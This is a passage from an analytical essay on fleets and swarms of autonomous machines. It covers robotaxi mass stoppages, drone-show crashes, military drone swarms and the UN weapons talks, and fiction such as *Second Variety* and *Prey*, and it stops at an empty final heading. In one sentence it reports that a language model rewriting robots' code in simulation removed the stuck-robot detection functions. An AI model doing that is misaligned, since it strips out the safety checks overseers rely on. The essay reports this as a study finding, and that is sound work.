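Chinese rules required such manoeuvres before the failure in Wuhan. Shanghai's scheme for testing cars without safety drivers, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案* (2023), contains requirements for detecting failures and for a minimal-risk strategy. In June 2026, the industry ministry invited comments on a draft national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, which it plans to bring into force on 1 July 2027, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). According to the Chinese commentary on Wuhan, the draft requires that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails,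 the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own onboard system and may not leave the problem to remote staff. This addresses the reported cause directly, but its effect depends largely on whether regulators accept a stop in the middle lane as "reasonable". S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* reported that the ministry's new standards also require systems that record data, which could make the next failure easier to explain.

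The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Much of its criticism concerns Waymo's use of staff overseas and signal delays, which averaged between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds one way. Neither explains why cars stood still for two minutes during the blackout. They were waiting for a person, and a signal that arrived a tenth of a second sooner would have made no difference. A rule on how quickly staff must respond during a surge in requests would address that wait more directly.

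Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they have too much to do. It can also bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. This is promising because the company can act before a backlog forms. However, offering fewer rides won't help the cars already on the road when the power goes out.

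Remote assistants' answers need to be correct as well as fast. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Staff who hurry through a long queue might make more mistakes like this.

### Drones that follow a script

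A programmer has usually decided where every drone in a light show will be at every moment, even though the show looks like the work of a swarm. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), its investigation of the Melbourne accident, describes one such system. Each drone independently followed its own list of timed positions and light colours, flying as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so they stayed apart only by keeping to their planned positions and times. They exchanged nothing that would make them a swarm in Vega and Nowzari's sense.

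The show in Sydney on 25 May 2026 used up to 1,000 drones of a different make, so its details may differ. In a statement included in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, its operator, the British company Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. The company said this made some drones' positions inaccurate, and they began emergency landings. It said the pilots ordered the whole fleet to stop in the air, checked that it was stable, and sent the unaffected drones home.

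A change in radio frequency could affect positions because drones that fly this close together need corrections to ordinary satellite positioning, which isn't accurate enough on its own. If they receive these corrections by radio, interference will make their positions less accurate. The company hasn't confirmed that this happened. It said there was no sign of foul play, but that it was still investigating all possibilities.

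Of the 89 lost drones, 83 fell into the harbour (City Hub, *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program*) and six landed on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*). Nobody was hurt. The organisers said that, to their knowledge, no drone had landed outside the planned exclusion zone, but a harbour worker said the drones appeared to be well outside their flying zone and fell within metres of people (Republic World, *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*). The ATSB is investigating and planned to review the drones' recorded data, which should help to settle the disagreement. It expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026 (ATSB, 2026). The festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

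Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, two robotics researchers in Queensland, found the outcome somewhat encouraging. They argue in ScienceAlert that people should judge autonomous aircraft by how they respond to failures, since an aircraft can't pull over, and that the safety procedures in Sydney did operate. Their argument seems fair for the drones that fell in the water, where the company loses a drone but few people are in danger. The six that hit boardwalks and a bridge are a better test, because an emergency landing there could have injured somebody.

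On 14 July 2023, a pilot in Melbourne launched 500 drones into winds above their limit and ordered them to hold their positions too late. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the control computer recorded errors for 45 drones, and within another 30 seconds 78 more were out of position. The script still moved the drones towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit. The pilot first tried to send the hold order about a minute after the first errors, but it failed because no drones were selected. A second order five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected.

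By then, many drones couldn't obey because the wind was too strong for them to hold their position. They collided and drifted out of the permitted area, and the computer lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds. In all, 427 fell into the harbour. The computer had displayed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know about that part of the screen, and the software had no wind alarm. The investigators also found that the pilot had an unusually high workload before the launch, partly because the client and senior managers kept interrupting.

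The operator now assigns two approved pilots to every show, tests the wind with individual drones beforehand, and has set several points at which the crew can call off a launch. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an automatic wind alarm.

### One cause, many machines

Separate failures would be very unlikely to stop so many cars in Wuhan at once. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given hour. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same hour is about one in 13 million. So when many units stop together, investigators should look for a common-mode failure first.

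| Incident | What the units shared | What they did | What this required | Source for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Dark signals, a rule about confirmation, one pool of staff | Asked and waited | Somebody free to answer | Company |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | A traffic jam | Waited | Battery charge | Press |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | A cloud service | Stopped in the lane | Working brakes | Press, no named source |
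| Sydney, May 2026 | A radio frequency | Landed, or held position and returned | Clear water or ground below, or accurate positioning | Company |
| Melbourne, July 2023 | The wind, and one pilot's screen | Held position, returned or landed | Enough power to resist the wind | Official investigation |

Several of these fallbacks depended on something the emergency had made scarce. The blackout created more requests for confirmation than the available people could handle. The wind in Melbourne pushed the drones out of place and also kept them from holding still. Spare capacity helps only if the same event can't exhaust it. Waymo's four remote centres, for example, protect it against a fire in one of them, but not against a surge of requests too large for all four.

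Goal divergence explains these cases much less well. No one has reported that the cars in San Francisco or Wuhan were following conflicting orders or had learned different habits. They got into trouble because they behaved alike. A fire crew behind a stopped robotaxi does want the car to move, but that conflict is between the company's rule and the city's needs, not between parts of the fleet.

When the computer lost contact with most of the drones in Melbourne, some were holding position, some were returning and some were landing, and seven of those still connected were trying to continue the show. The drones had shared a script until the wind and the pilot's orders put them into different modes, so the failure caused the divergence, rather than the other way round.

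Companies can reduce common-mode failures by making their units less alike. They might install an update on a tenth of the fleet first, or connect half the cars to a separate cloud service. But units with different software may respond differently to the same situation, which is one way goals drift apart. This risk is small if a staged update ends after a few days, but larger if the company keeps two versions permanently. The people in charge then have to know which cars run which version.

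### What a few cases cannot show about frequency

These incidents became known because anybody on the street could see and film them. A fleet whose parts slowly developed different habits might look only slightly inefficient, and the company would have no obvious reason to announce it. So the incidents are good evidence that common-mode failures happen in service, but they don't show that goal divergence is rare.

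They also can't show how often mass stoppages happen. Suppose a fleet has one in its first year. If such events happen at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one in 40 years to between five and six a year. Even this wide range assumes that the fleet stays the same, but companies add cars and change their software after every failure. It also assumes that somebody chose the fleet before knowing what would happen to it, whereas this section discusses San Francisco and Wuhan because their fleets stopped.

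The distances and crash rates that companies publish leave out some of the risks of running a fleet. Baidu reported about 34 million kilometres of autonomous driving in the third quarter of 2026, and its chief executive claimed that robotaxis are roughly ten times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. These are the companies' own figures, and even if they are accurate, a robotaxi that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes doesn't add to the crash count. If a hundred cars share a cloud service, an outage can affect all of them at once, so their combined distance doesn't amount to a hundred independent tests of that risk.

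To estimate how often fleets fail together, a regulator would need a record of every large power cut, cloud failure and mobile network outage, whether or not any cars stopped. For each event, the regulator would need to know how many cars were on the road, what share stopped and for how long. The record would also have to include the smaller outages that Waymo says its cars handled well.

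## Military swarms in field reports and in law

Armies publish even less about their machines than robotaxi companies do. Most of what outsiders know about groups of drones in combat comes from the war in Ukraine, where people call almost any large drone attack a "swarm". Groups whose drones reportedly coordinate with one another are much smaller.

### What Ukraine and Russia fly

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in several time zones with roughly 100 small drones, which it had smuggled close to their targets in wooden containers. Burak Oktenli writes in *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, that each drone reportedly had its own pilot. People therefore coordinated the drones. If one failed, another would take over its target only if a pilot sent it there.

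The Wall Street Journal described a more decentralised system in September 2025. Ukrainian units had been using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer for about a year, first to lay mines and later to attack Russian positions. In a common operation, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator gives them a zone to search and the order to attack when they find an enemy position. The scout maps the route, and the drones decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when.

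One officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown up to eight. Swarmer, which sells the software, said it had tested it with 25. Even if these figures are right, the groups are far smaller than the one in DARPA's OFFSET trial. The drones also decide only a small part of the mission by themselves.

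Ukraine's military intelligence service described the Russian V2U in June 2025 as an attack drone that can search for and select targets on its own. V2Us in a group reportedly watch one another to take targets in order. Coordinating by sight is useful in a war with heavy jamming because it needs no radio link that the enemy could block.

The reported weakness is that if a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may turn the wrong way and lead its followers off course. Suppose six drones fly in a line and smoke hides drone 2 from drone 3, which turns the wrong way. Drone 4 can detect the turn but not whether it was planned, so it follows, and drones 5 and 6 do the same. Four of the six are now off course because one lost sight of the drone ahead, and without a radio link nobody can call them back.

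Designers could give each drone its own numbered target before take-off. A drone that lost sight of the others would then continue to its target, and the error would not spread. But if a drone crashed, no other drone would attack its target. The error is more dangerous in weapons that select their own targets than in other robots, because drones that arrive in the wrong place may find something there to attack.

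### What wartime reporting can establish

Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a computer powerful enough to recognise vehicles, but not that the drone chose its last target. The computer could instead have kept the drone pointed at a vehicle that a pilot had marked.

Videos of attacks are weaker evidence of coordination than they seem. Drones that arrive together may each have a pilot, follow a timed script like the light-show drones in Melbourne, follow a leader, or exchange messages. Only a disturbance can show which of these is happening, as with Vega and Nowzari's circling objects, so reports of failure are more useful than footage of an attack that went smoothly. For instance, the V2U's reported weakness would be hard to explain if every drone had its own pilot.

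Manufacturers release information that will attract customers, and armies want the enemy to overestimate some of their weapons and overlook others. Ukraine also publishes the foreign parts it finds in Russian drones to press for tighter sanctions, which gives it a reason to emphasise the V2U's computer. The accounts may still be true, but a detail is more credible if both sides report it or a third party has examined the hardware.

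Success and error rates mostly can't be calculated from the field reports. "More than a hundred" uses could include ninety successes or thirty, and a unit might save its new software for clear nights and easy targets. Testing whether shared decisions help would require records of comparable missions with and without them, including failed missions, and only the armies have those records. The reporting supports the claim that small groups of drones have shared decisions in combat, but not claims about how well they do it or how often they attack the wrong target.

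### What a person has to decide

Nearly every government in the debate accepts that people must control these weapons in some way. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, though it wants each state to choose the form of control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The dispute over *meaningful human control* is about what a person must decide and how long before the attack.

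An autonomous weapon applies force to whatever fits a general "target profile", so its user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The British disarmament group Article 36 supported this description of the problem in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). In 2025 the chair of the UN talks asked governments whether a person could still control such a weapon indirectly, before it selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

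Suppose an operator sends out eight drones to attack a rocket launcher and a radar truck. She lets them operate for 30 minutes in a zone two kilometres across and make at most four attacks, only on military vehicles. Then a jammer cuts her off from the drones, and the one heading for the launcher crashes. The others reassign the launcher to another drone.

The strictest standard would require a person to approve each target. Another drone may then attack the launcher, because the operator approved the target and not the drone. If the launcher has driven away and the drones find a fuel truck instead, they must leave it alone. The rule is clear, and a drone can follow it without contact with the operator. But an approval can become outdated, since an ambulance may be standing next to the launcher twenty minutes later. According to Oktenli, Richard Moyes of Article 36 argues that human decision-making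 stops being meaningful if people don't know how current the machine's information was. An approval should therefore expire, just as a robot's permission to move can.

Campaigners come closest to this standard, though they don't necessarily ask for approval of each target. Article 36 wants to ban any weapon that lacks meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, told delegates that accountability is possible only with such control.

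A second approach limits what the weapon may do and lets it choose targets within those limits. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, proposes limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) goes further. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

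In the example, the drones may attack the fuel truck if it is a military vehicle inside the zone. Whether the limits hold after the loss of contact depends on what each drone can check by itself:

| Limit | What a cut-off drone needs | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A working clock | Rarely, if the clock is sound |
| Area | Its own position | Jamming also blocks satellite positioning, and the drone strays over the boundary |
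| Target type | Reliable recognition | All the drones run the same software and make the same mistake |
| Number of attacks | A count that includes the other drones' attacks | The group splits, and each part uses up the remaining allowance |

Suppose the drones have made two of their four permitted attacks when they split into two groups. Each group has a record of two attacks and permission for two more, so the total could reach six. To prevent this, the operator could give four of the drones one single-use permission each before take-off. The drones could then make no more than four attacks however they split, but a permission would be lost if the drone holding it crashed before using it.

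The December 2025 draft would also require that a weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Reassigning the launcher from one drone to another is hardly a significant change. Switching from the launcher to the fuel truck is harder to classify, because the target changes but the zone and the type of target don't. Two governments could accept the draft and still disagree about whether that switch needs human intervention.

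A third view relies on the judgement of the commander who approves the whole mission. Türkiye holds a similar position. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement in the experts' final report create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. On this view, if a responsible commander judged the mission lawful before launch, losing contact doesn't matter, because she wasn't required to do anything afterwards. This standard is the easiest to meet under jamming, but it doesn't restrain the drones. If she knew that they would attack any military vehicle in the zone, she can reasonably be held responsible for the fuel truck. It is less obvious that she decided anything about a village that four drones reached by following a wrong turn.

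### The case for autonomy under jamming

The main military argument for letting drones decide more is that their links to operators can be jammed. Oktenli attributes a steady move towards onboard autonomy in Ukraine to electronic warfare, which cuts these links. A remotely piloted drone that loses its link a few seconds before impact may crash into whatever is below it, but one that can keep tracking the vehicle its pilot chose will probably still hit that vehicle. Russia argues more broadly that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that the law of war seeks to limit.

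There is also a tactical argument for letting drones continue an attack after they lose contact. If every drone had to abandon its attack, a defender could stop any attack by switching on a jammer. A robotaxi company can accept a fleet that halts when its cloud service fails, but an army is unlikely to accept a weapon that its enemy can turn off.

These arguments are strongest for finishing an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, and much weaker for choosing a new target. A government could allow the first and forbid the second, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the rule was being followed. Software that can find the chosen truck again after it passes behind a house can probably also find a similar truck, so the difference between the two may be a few lines of code.

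Drones can sometimes keep working under jamming without being autonomous. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't block. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag on trees. Drones flying in a group could also tangle their cables, so this works better for a single piloted drone than for a swarm.

### Who answers for an attack

Critics reply that when drones choose targets together, nobody is clearly responsible. Oktenli summarises four reasons given in 2022 by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Lawyers disagree about how existing rules apply to these weapons. Unpredictable software makes older disputes about blame harder to resolve. Many people contribute, from programmers to commanders, so each bears only a small part of the responsibility. A commander may also be unable to foresee what the weapon will do when she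 commits to using it.

Oktenli adds that the difficulty depends on how the drones combine their decisions, and he distinguishes three arrangements:

| How the group decides | Oktenli's example | Where to look for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone attacks only when its own conditions are met | Small Ukrainian teams early in the war | Recorded confirmations by people |
| The attack succeeds if enough drones get through | Ukraine's growing use of coordinated drones | Spread over the whole operation |
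| One drone leads and the rest follow | Russian long-range strikes | The person who set the leader's instructions |

The third arrangement makes one person easy to find, but an enemy who deceives the leader also deceives all its followers. The V2U has a similar weakness, and one person is harder to find because any drone in the line can accidentally become the leader.

One reply is that the law already covers these cases, since states remain responsible for what their forces do and courts can prosecute individuals for war crimes. This is convincing for states but less so for individuals. A victim's government can identify whose drones attacked without knowing which one chose the target, but a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who couldn't foresee an attack may have had neither. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the experts' talks, noted that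 governments disagree on whether the law has such gaps, ThePrint reported.

Better records are another answer. A drone could log what its sensors detected, its level of confidence, when it made a decision and whether it later changed that decision. Oktenli considers a record that nobody can alter a minimum requirement. But he warns that an enemy might feed a swarm slightly false information for weeks, and the log would then be a consistent account of things that weren't there. A more basic problem is that an attack drone's explosion destroys its log. The drone would have to transmit the log first, and jamming can prevent that. A scout that returns could carry copies home.

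Oktenli's own remedy applies before a swarm flies. International law already requires states to review new weapons, and he wants the reviewer to be able to say where a human judgement sits in each mode of operation. For the eight drones, the most important mode to review would be the one that begins when they lose contact. Oktenli goes too far when he says designers are removing the human decision altogether, because someone still decides to launch. A good review would establish what that person knew about reassignment. She still would not have made every choice the drones made later, so "untraceable" describes some individual attacks better than it describes the mission.

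### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their group of experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026.

Their December 2025 draft does not contain the word "swarm", but it defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Eight cooperating drones could therefore count as one weapon, and a limit of four attacks per weapon would apply to all of them together. If the drones split into two groups, it is unclear whether they are still one weapon with four attacks or have become two with four each. Another provision would require that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or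 disable itself, so a swarm that no stop order can reach could still comply if its drones disable themselves.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes to the text. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that, the day before, the chair proposed removing a paragraph that, by Austria's account, dealt partly with the manufacture of these weapons. He also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer, though whether a new target is a material change is just as open to dispute. The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text specified that humans exercise the control. Austria complained afterwards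 that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, members gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, whose forces have more reason than most to want these weapons, was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

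Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. A majority isn't enough under the treaty's consensus rule, so some observers and former military officials suggest moving the negotiations elsewhere. A separate treaty could pass without Russia's or America's consent, but it wouldn't bind either country unless that country joined.

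## What fiction says about machines that act as one

Novelists wrote about weapons that choose their own targets decades before governments met in Geneva to discuss them. In *Second Variety*, Dick (1953) imagined robots that track people by their body heat, repair themselves and come from underground factories that nobody dares to visit. An engineer can follow a failure through a story like this and check whether each step could happen in a real system.

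Four of the six works discussed here are about machines: Dick's story, Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) and Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels (from 2016), in which computers run copies of a dead man's mind. Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) is only partly about machines, because it has both a ship's AI that acts through human bodies and a human ruler with many bodies. Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is included only for its idea of group minds, which in the novel are packs of animals.

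### Swarms that nobody can talk to

In *The Invincible*, a spaceship's crew searches a desert planet for a sister ship that has stopped transmitting. They find swarms of tiny flying machines. The machines are harmless in small numbers, but when threatened they gather into a huge cloud whose magnetic field wipes people's memories. One scientist suggests that alien robots outlived their makers millions of years ago and kept building new robots with small changes, while the different kinds fought one another and the planet's animals.

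The literary scholar Hayles (2020), in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, explains that the smallest kind of robot won because the robots ran on sunlight and smaller machines need less energy. Geometry supports this, since a machine half as long in every dimension has a quarter of the surface and an eighth of the weight, so it catches twice as much sunlight per gram. Each machine has very little intelligence, but simple rules are enough for the cloud to defend itself.

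The makers died, but nobody on the planet rebelled or gave a bad order, and no part of the cloud has a plan that the crew could ask it to change. According to *Lem at Amazon*, a page on the writer's official website (Lem.pl), Lem was very sceptical about contact with other civilisations and made his aliens, including this cloud, too different from people for either side to benefit.

The nearest engineering counterpart to Lem's flies is a robot swarm with no central controller. Hayles writes that later research has confirmed Lem's insight that a few simple rules can produce complex behaviour. Robots that form a ring using only a one-bit sensor support this. But Lem's flies also have to reproduce, and warehouse robots don't build their own replacements. If their operators disappeared, robots that dock at their own chargers could keep going for as long as the electricity lasted, and then they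 would wear out. Lem's crew also arrives millions of years too late to add safeguards, whereas engineers can build in a stop order and permission that expires.

Hayles compares the cloud to a school of fish, which follows the fish closest to a predator because that fish has the most to lose and will try hardest to escape. Following a neighbour helps only when the neighbour has useful information. Russian drones that coordinate by sight, for example, reportedly go astray when they follow a drone that is lost.

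The novel also contrasts how people and swarms treat missing members. The captain lets his first officer, Rohan, decide whether to risk another man to find out if four missing crew members are still alive, though they are almost certainly dead. Hayles points out that this gamble makes sense only if each person is uniquely valuable, whereas the swarm can replace any of its members. Engineers often treat cheap robots as replaceable too. That may make sense financially, but a lost drone can still fall on somebody, so its owner may need to search for it even if the swarm can work without it.

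### A swarm that keeps learning after release

In *Prey*, a company makes microscopic robots that are meant to work together as a swarm. Their software keeps a scattered group working towards one target by imitating predators. The swarm can't cope with wind, so the company secretly releases it into the Nevada desert to evolve until it can. The robots run on sunlight and reproduce with the help of bacteria. They soon start hunting animals, and then people.

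The company wanted only one change, but any trait that helps the robots multiply in the desert will spread. Nobody reviews what else changes between generations.

Two cases from robotics resemble parts of this. Copies of a robot's policy diverge when they train in different places. In simulated missions, a language model that rewrote robots' code sometimes removed the functions that detected stuck robots. In both cases, people specified one improvement and did not constrain other behaviour.

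The comparison fails in several ways. The rewritten code came from a single outside service, so a person or a test program could have checked it before it reached the robots. Drift in real robot arms has looked like clumsiness, such as a poor grip on a cube, rather than hunting.

The chase scenes are physically implausible too. A water droplet a hundredth of a millimetre across falls through still air at about 3 millimetres per second, because drag slows such small things so much. A machine of the same size and weight with just enough thrust to lift itself would fly at about that speed. To keep up with a person running at 3 metres per second, it would need thrust of about a thousand times its weight.

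The most realistic part of *Prey* may be the company. Its project manager blames the escape on contractors who installed air filters badly, and the programmer it hires to help learns only at the end that the release was deliberate. Outsiders investigating a failure in a real fleet can be in a similar position, since they often depend on the operator to tell them the cause. Baidu, for example, was silent about the stoppage in Wuhan, though nobody has shown that it was hiding anything like this.

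### A stop signal that stops working

Dick's story takes place in the ruins of a war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations. The UN has built "claws", metal spheres with spinning blades that kill anything warm. Its own soldiers are safe only while they wear a wrist tab whose radiation switches off any claw that comes close.

Automated factories make the claws, and people stay away because the factories are too dangerous to approach. The factories begin to design new types. Some look human and have a lead lining that blocks the radiation from the tabs.

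The claws keep running unless they receive a signal to stop. The lead lining blocks that signal, as a jammer would, and so makes them more dangerous. If the claws could attack only while receiving a permission signal, the lining would have made them harmless. An army might still reject that design, because an enemy could switch the claws off by jamming the signal.

The lining is also a change that no inspector approved. Major Hendricks, the main character, notices early on that more and more of the robots are of types he has never seen, but he walks on, and nobody near him can stop or correct what the factories are doing. The story is least like present systems here, since no fleet operator has a factory that designs, builds and sends out new models without people. Software updates are a closer match, because an automatic update could remove a safeguard from thousands of units overnight without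 any new hardware.

### Impostors in a small group

Much of the story takes place in a cellar among four characters. Hendricks and a soldier called Rudi are human. Klaus and Tasso, who appear to be another soldier and a young woman, are robots of two different types. The theorem on Byzantine members guarantees agreement among four only if at most one of them is false, so this group has no such guarantee even before anyone becomes suspicious.

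Their evidence is also poor. They have metal plates from two types of robot, numbered one and three, and reasonably conclude that a second type must exist, but they also assume that there are only three. Klaus shoots Rudi and claims he was the missing type, but the remains turn out to be human. Later Tasso destroys Klaus, who really is a robot, and Hendricks assumes Klaus was the second type. Hendricks finds out too late that Klaus was the fourth type and Tasso is the second.

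In the experiments where robots voted to expel members, they also removed honest robots by mistake, and Rudi's death is the same kind of error. Those votes are also weak against a false member that behaves well until the others trust it, as Tasso does. She pulls Hendricks out of a fight and shoots an impostor, and he later leads her to a hidden escape rocket. It has only one seat, and she knocks him down when he tries to stop her from taking it. She then promises to send help, and in return he tells her the signal that will guide the rocket to the humans' Moon base.

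The simple tests don't help much. An earlier robot, which looks like a boy, refuses all food, and Hendricks decides the boy must be a mutant with a special diet. A test based on eating would have caught the boy but cleared Tasso, who drinks coffee.

Hendricks calls his own bunker by radio, and a flat voice answers with his officer's name. He asks the officer to come up to the surface, but the voice keeps telling him to come down. His request is a reasonable test, but it reveals the deception only because the robots handle it badly. Engineers can give every robot a secret key and check its signature. That would be a stronger test, but an intruder who had taken over the officer's radio could still use the key inside it.

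At the end of the story, Hendricks realises that Tasso's type built a bomb to use against the other types. Tasso said earlier that each type comes from a different factory and that the factories barely communicate, though she is not a reliable witness. Dick doesn't explain why the types would want to destroy one another. Isolation can make groups of robots behave differently, but it isn't enough to make one group attack another. In real systems, such conflict is more likely to come from rival owners or an intruder.

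### One authority in many bodies

In *Ancillary Justice*, the AI of a warship acts through thousands of captured human bodies, which it controls with implants. An attack destroys the ship, and only one body survives. It has the ship's memories and some of its skills, but it can no longer watch a whole town through many pairs of eyes. It spends almost two decades planning revenge on the ruler who caused the loss.

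In the experiments with attachable robots, a part that separated from a larger body also became its own brain, but it kept following a program people had written. Leckie's survivor makes a new plan, and nobody who commanded the ship has authority over what is left of it. A better comparison may be a drone that is still flying after its operator has recorded it as destroyed. The operator has removed it from the list of members, so nobody is trying to contact it or checking what its last orders were.

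The ruler, Anaander Mianaai, governs through many bodies in distant places, and any one of them can give orders in her name. The bodies come to disagree about how to run the empire and form factions. Each faction hides its actions from the others, because openly admitting them would start a war. Ships and stations receive secret, equally valid orders from both sides.

This resembles split brain, but the factions have not lost contact, so restoring communication can't reunite them. The design flaw is that every body has full authority. In CAP theorem terms, the ruler has chosen availability, because a local body can always answer at once. If important orders needed approval from most of her bodies, two factions could not both pass them. But her bodies are spread over many star systems, so this rule would make her government extremely slow.

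A company could make the same mistake by giving several control centres the same key and letting any of them command the whole fleet. If two centres sent conflicting orders, a robot could confirm that both were genuine but have no basis for choosing between them. Separate keys would at least show which centre sent each order.

The ruler hides her division because she understands what would happen if it came out. Two parts of a fleet, by contrast, have no reason of their own to hide a disagreement, and engineers can compare their logs. In Leckie's two sequels, the ruler's factions go to war and are not reunited, and the people and AIs in one region end up arranging their own government.

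### Copies and replacement parts

Taylor's main character, a programmer called Bob, wakes up after his death as software that controls a space probe. The probe can build more probes, and Bob puts a copy of himself in each. The copies differ in temperament as soon as they wake up, and they choose new names. Their different experiences then make them even less alike. In a later novel, *Heaven's River* (2020), groups of copies come into open conflict over whether to interfere with other species.

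Engineers would not expect the first of these changes, because exact copies of a program given the same input and random numbers will produce the same output, apart from small hardware effects. The later changes are more believable, since local training makes copies of a policy drift apart, and language-model agents in a network can settle on different conventions without retraining.

The Bobs' names show who is who, which is an advantage over many fleets. If a company's robots trained locally but kept the same version number, the person in charge would have no sign that they had become different. Instead of trying to merge back into one person, the Bobs share news and cooperate on some projects. This avoids averaging policies that no longer match, but it means nobody can direct them all.

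In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a pack of doglike animals, usually four to eight, forms a single mind by sharing thoughts through sound. The members have to stay close together to think, but if two packs come too close to each other, their thoughts interfere. A pack can replace a member that dies, but its character may change, and a mind made from parts of two packs can struggle over which part is in charge.

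By contrast, when the attachable robots replaced a faulty part, the program stayed the same. Replacing a member is riskier if the members have learned different things and decide together. If three of five robots prefer to keep searching and two prefer to return to base, replacing one of the three with a robot that prefers to return changes the majority, even though the other four robots are the same as before.

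Even if an engineer tested the replacement robot by itself and found nothing wrong, she would have to test the group again. The comparison with Vinge's animals shouldn't go further, because one of them can barely think on its own, while a warehouse cart without its neighbours can still drive, brake and call for help.

### Rebellion and the single weak point

Few of these machines rebel. Lem's swarm has no intentions. The claws carry out their original purpose, and Tasso tells her companions, "They're doing what you Yanks designed them to do." The clearest rebel is Leckie's ship, which attacks one of the ruler's bodies after obeying her order to kill an officer it cares about.

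Still, most of these plots depend on intention: impostors lie, a ruler deceives herself, and copies quarrel over principles. The robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco had no such motives and were just waiting for an answer.

Another familiar pattern is the single weak point whose destruction ends the threat. In the film *The Phantom Menace* (1999), for example, an army of robots collapses when somebody destroys the ship that controls it. The six works follow this pattern less often than one might expect:

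| Work | What the characters attack | Does this end the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Invincible* | Parts of the cloud | No, and the expedition prepares to leave |
| *Prey* | A nest, then the bacteria that help to make the robots | Yes, as far as the characters know |
| Dick's story | A bunker full of robots | No, because more are expected within about three hours |
| *Ancillary Justice* | Some of the ruler's bodies | No, and her war with herself comes into the open |
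| Bobiverse novels | Various enemies | No single target could undo the differences among the copies |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | The Blight, a hostile superintelligence, with a weapon made to stop it | Mostly, but remnants of it return in the sequel |

*Prey* fits the pattern of a single weak point well, and Vinge's novel fits it only through the Blight, since his packs have no such weakness. Dick gives the weak point to the humans instead of the robots, because one rocket and one sequence of coloured flares are enough to get an enemy into the humans' last refuge.

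Real fleets often depend on a single shared component, such as a cloud service. A common-mode failure that stops all the machines ends a threat only if they are more dangerous moving than stopped. Losing the shared component would be the happy ending in a film, but in Wuhan, if the press explanation is right, it left passengers stranded in traffic.

### Whether stories help engineers

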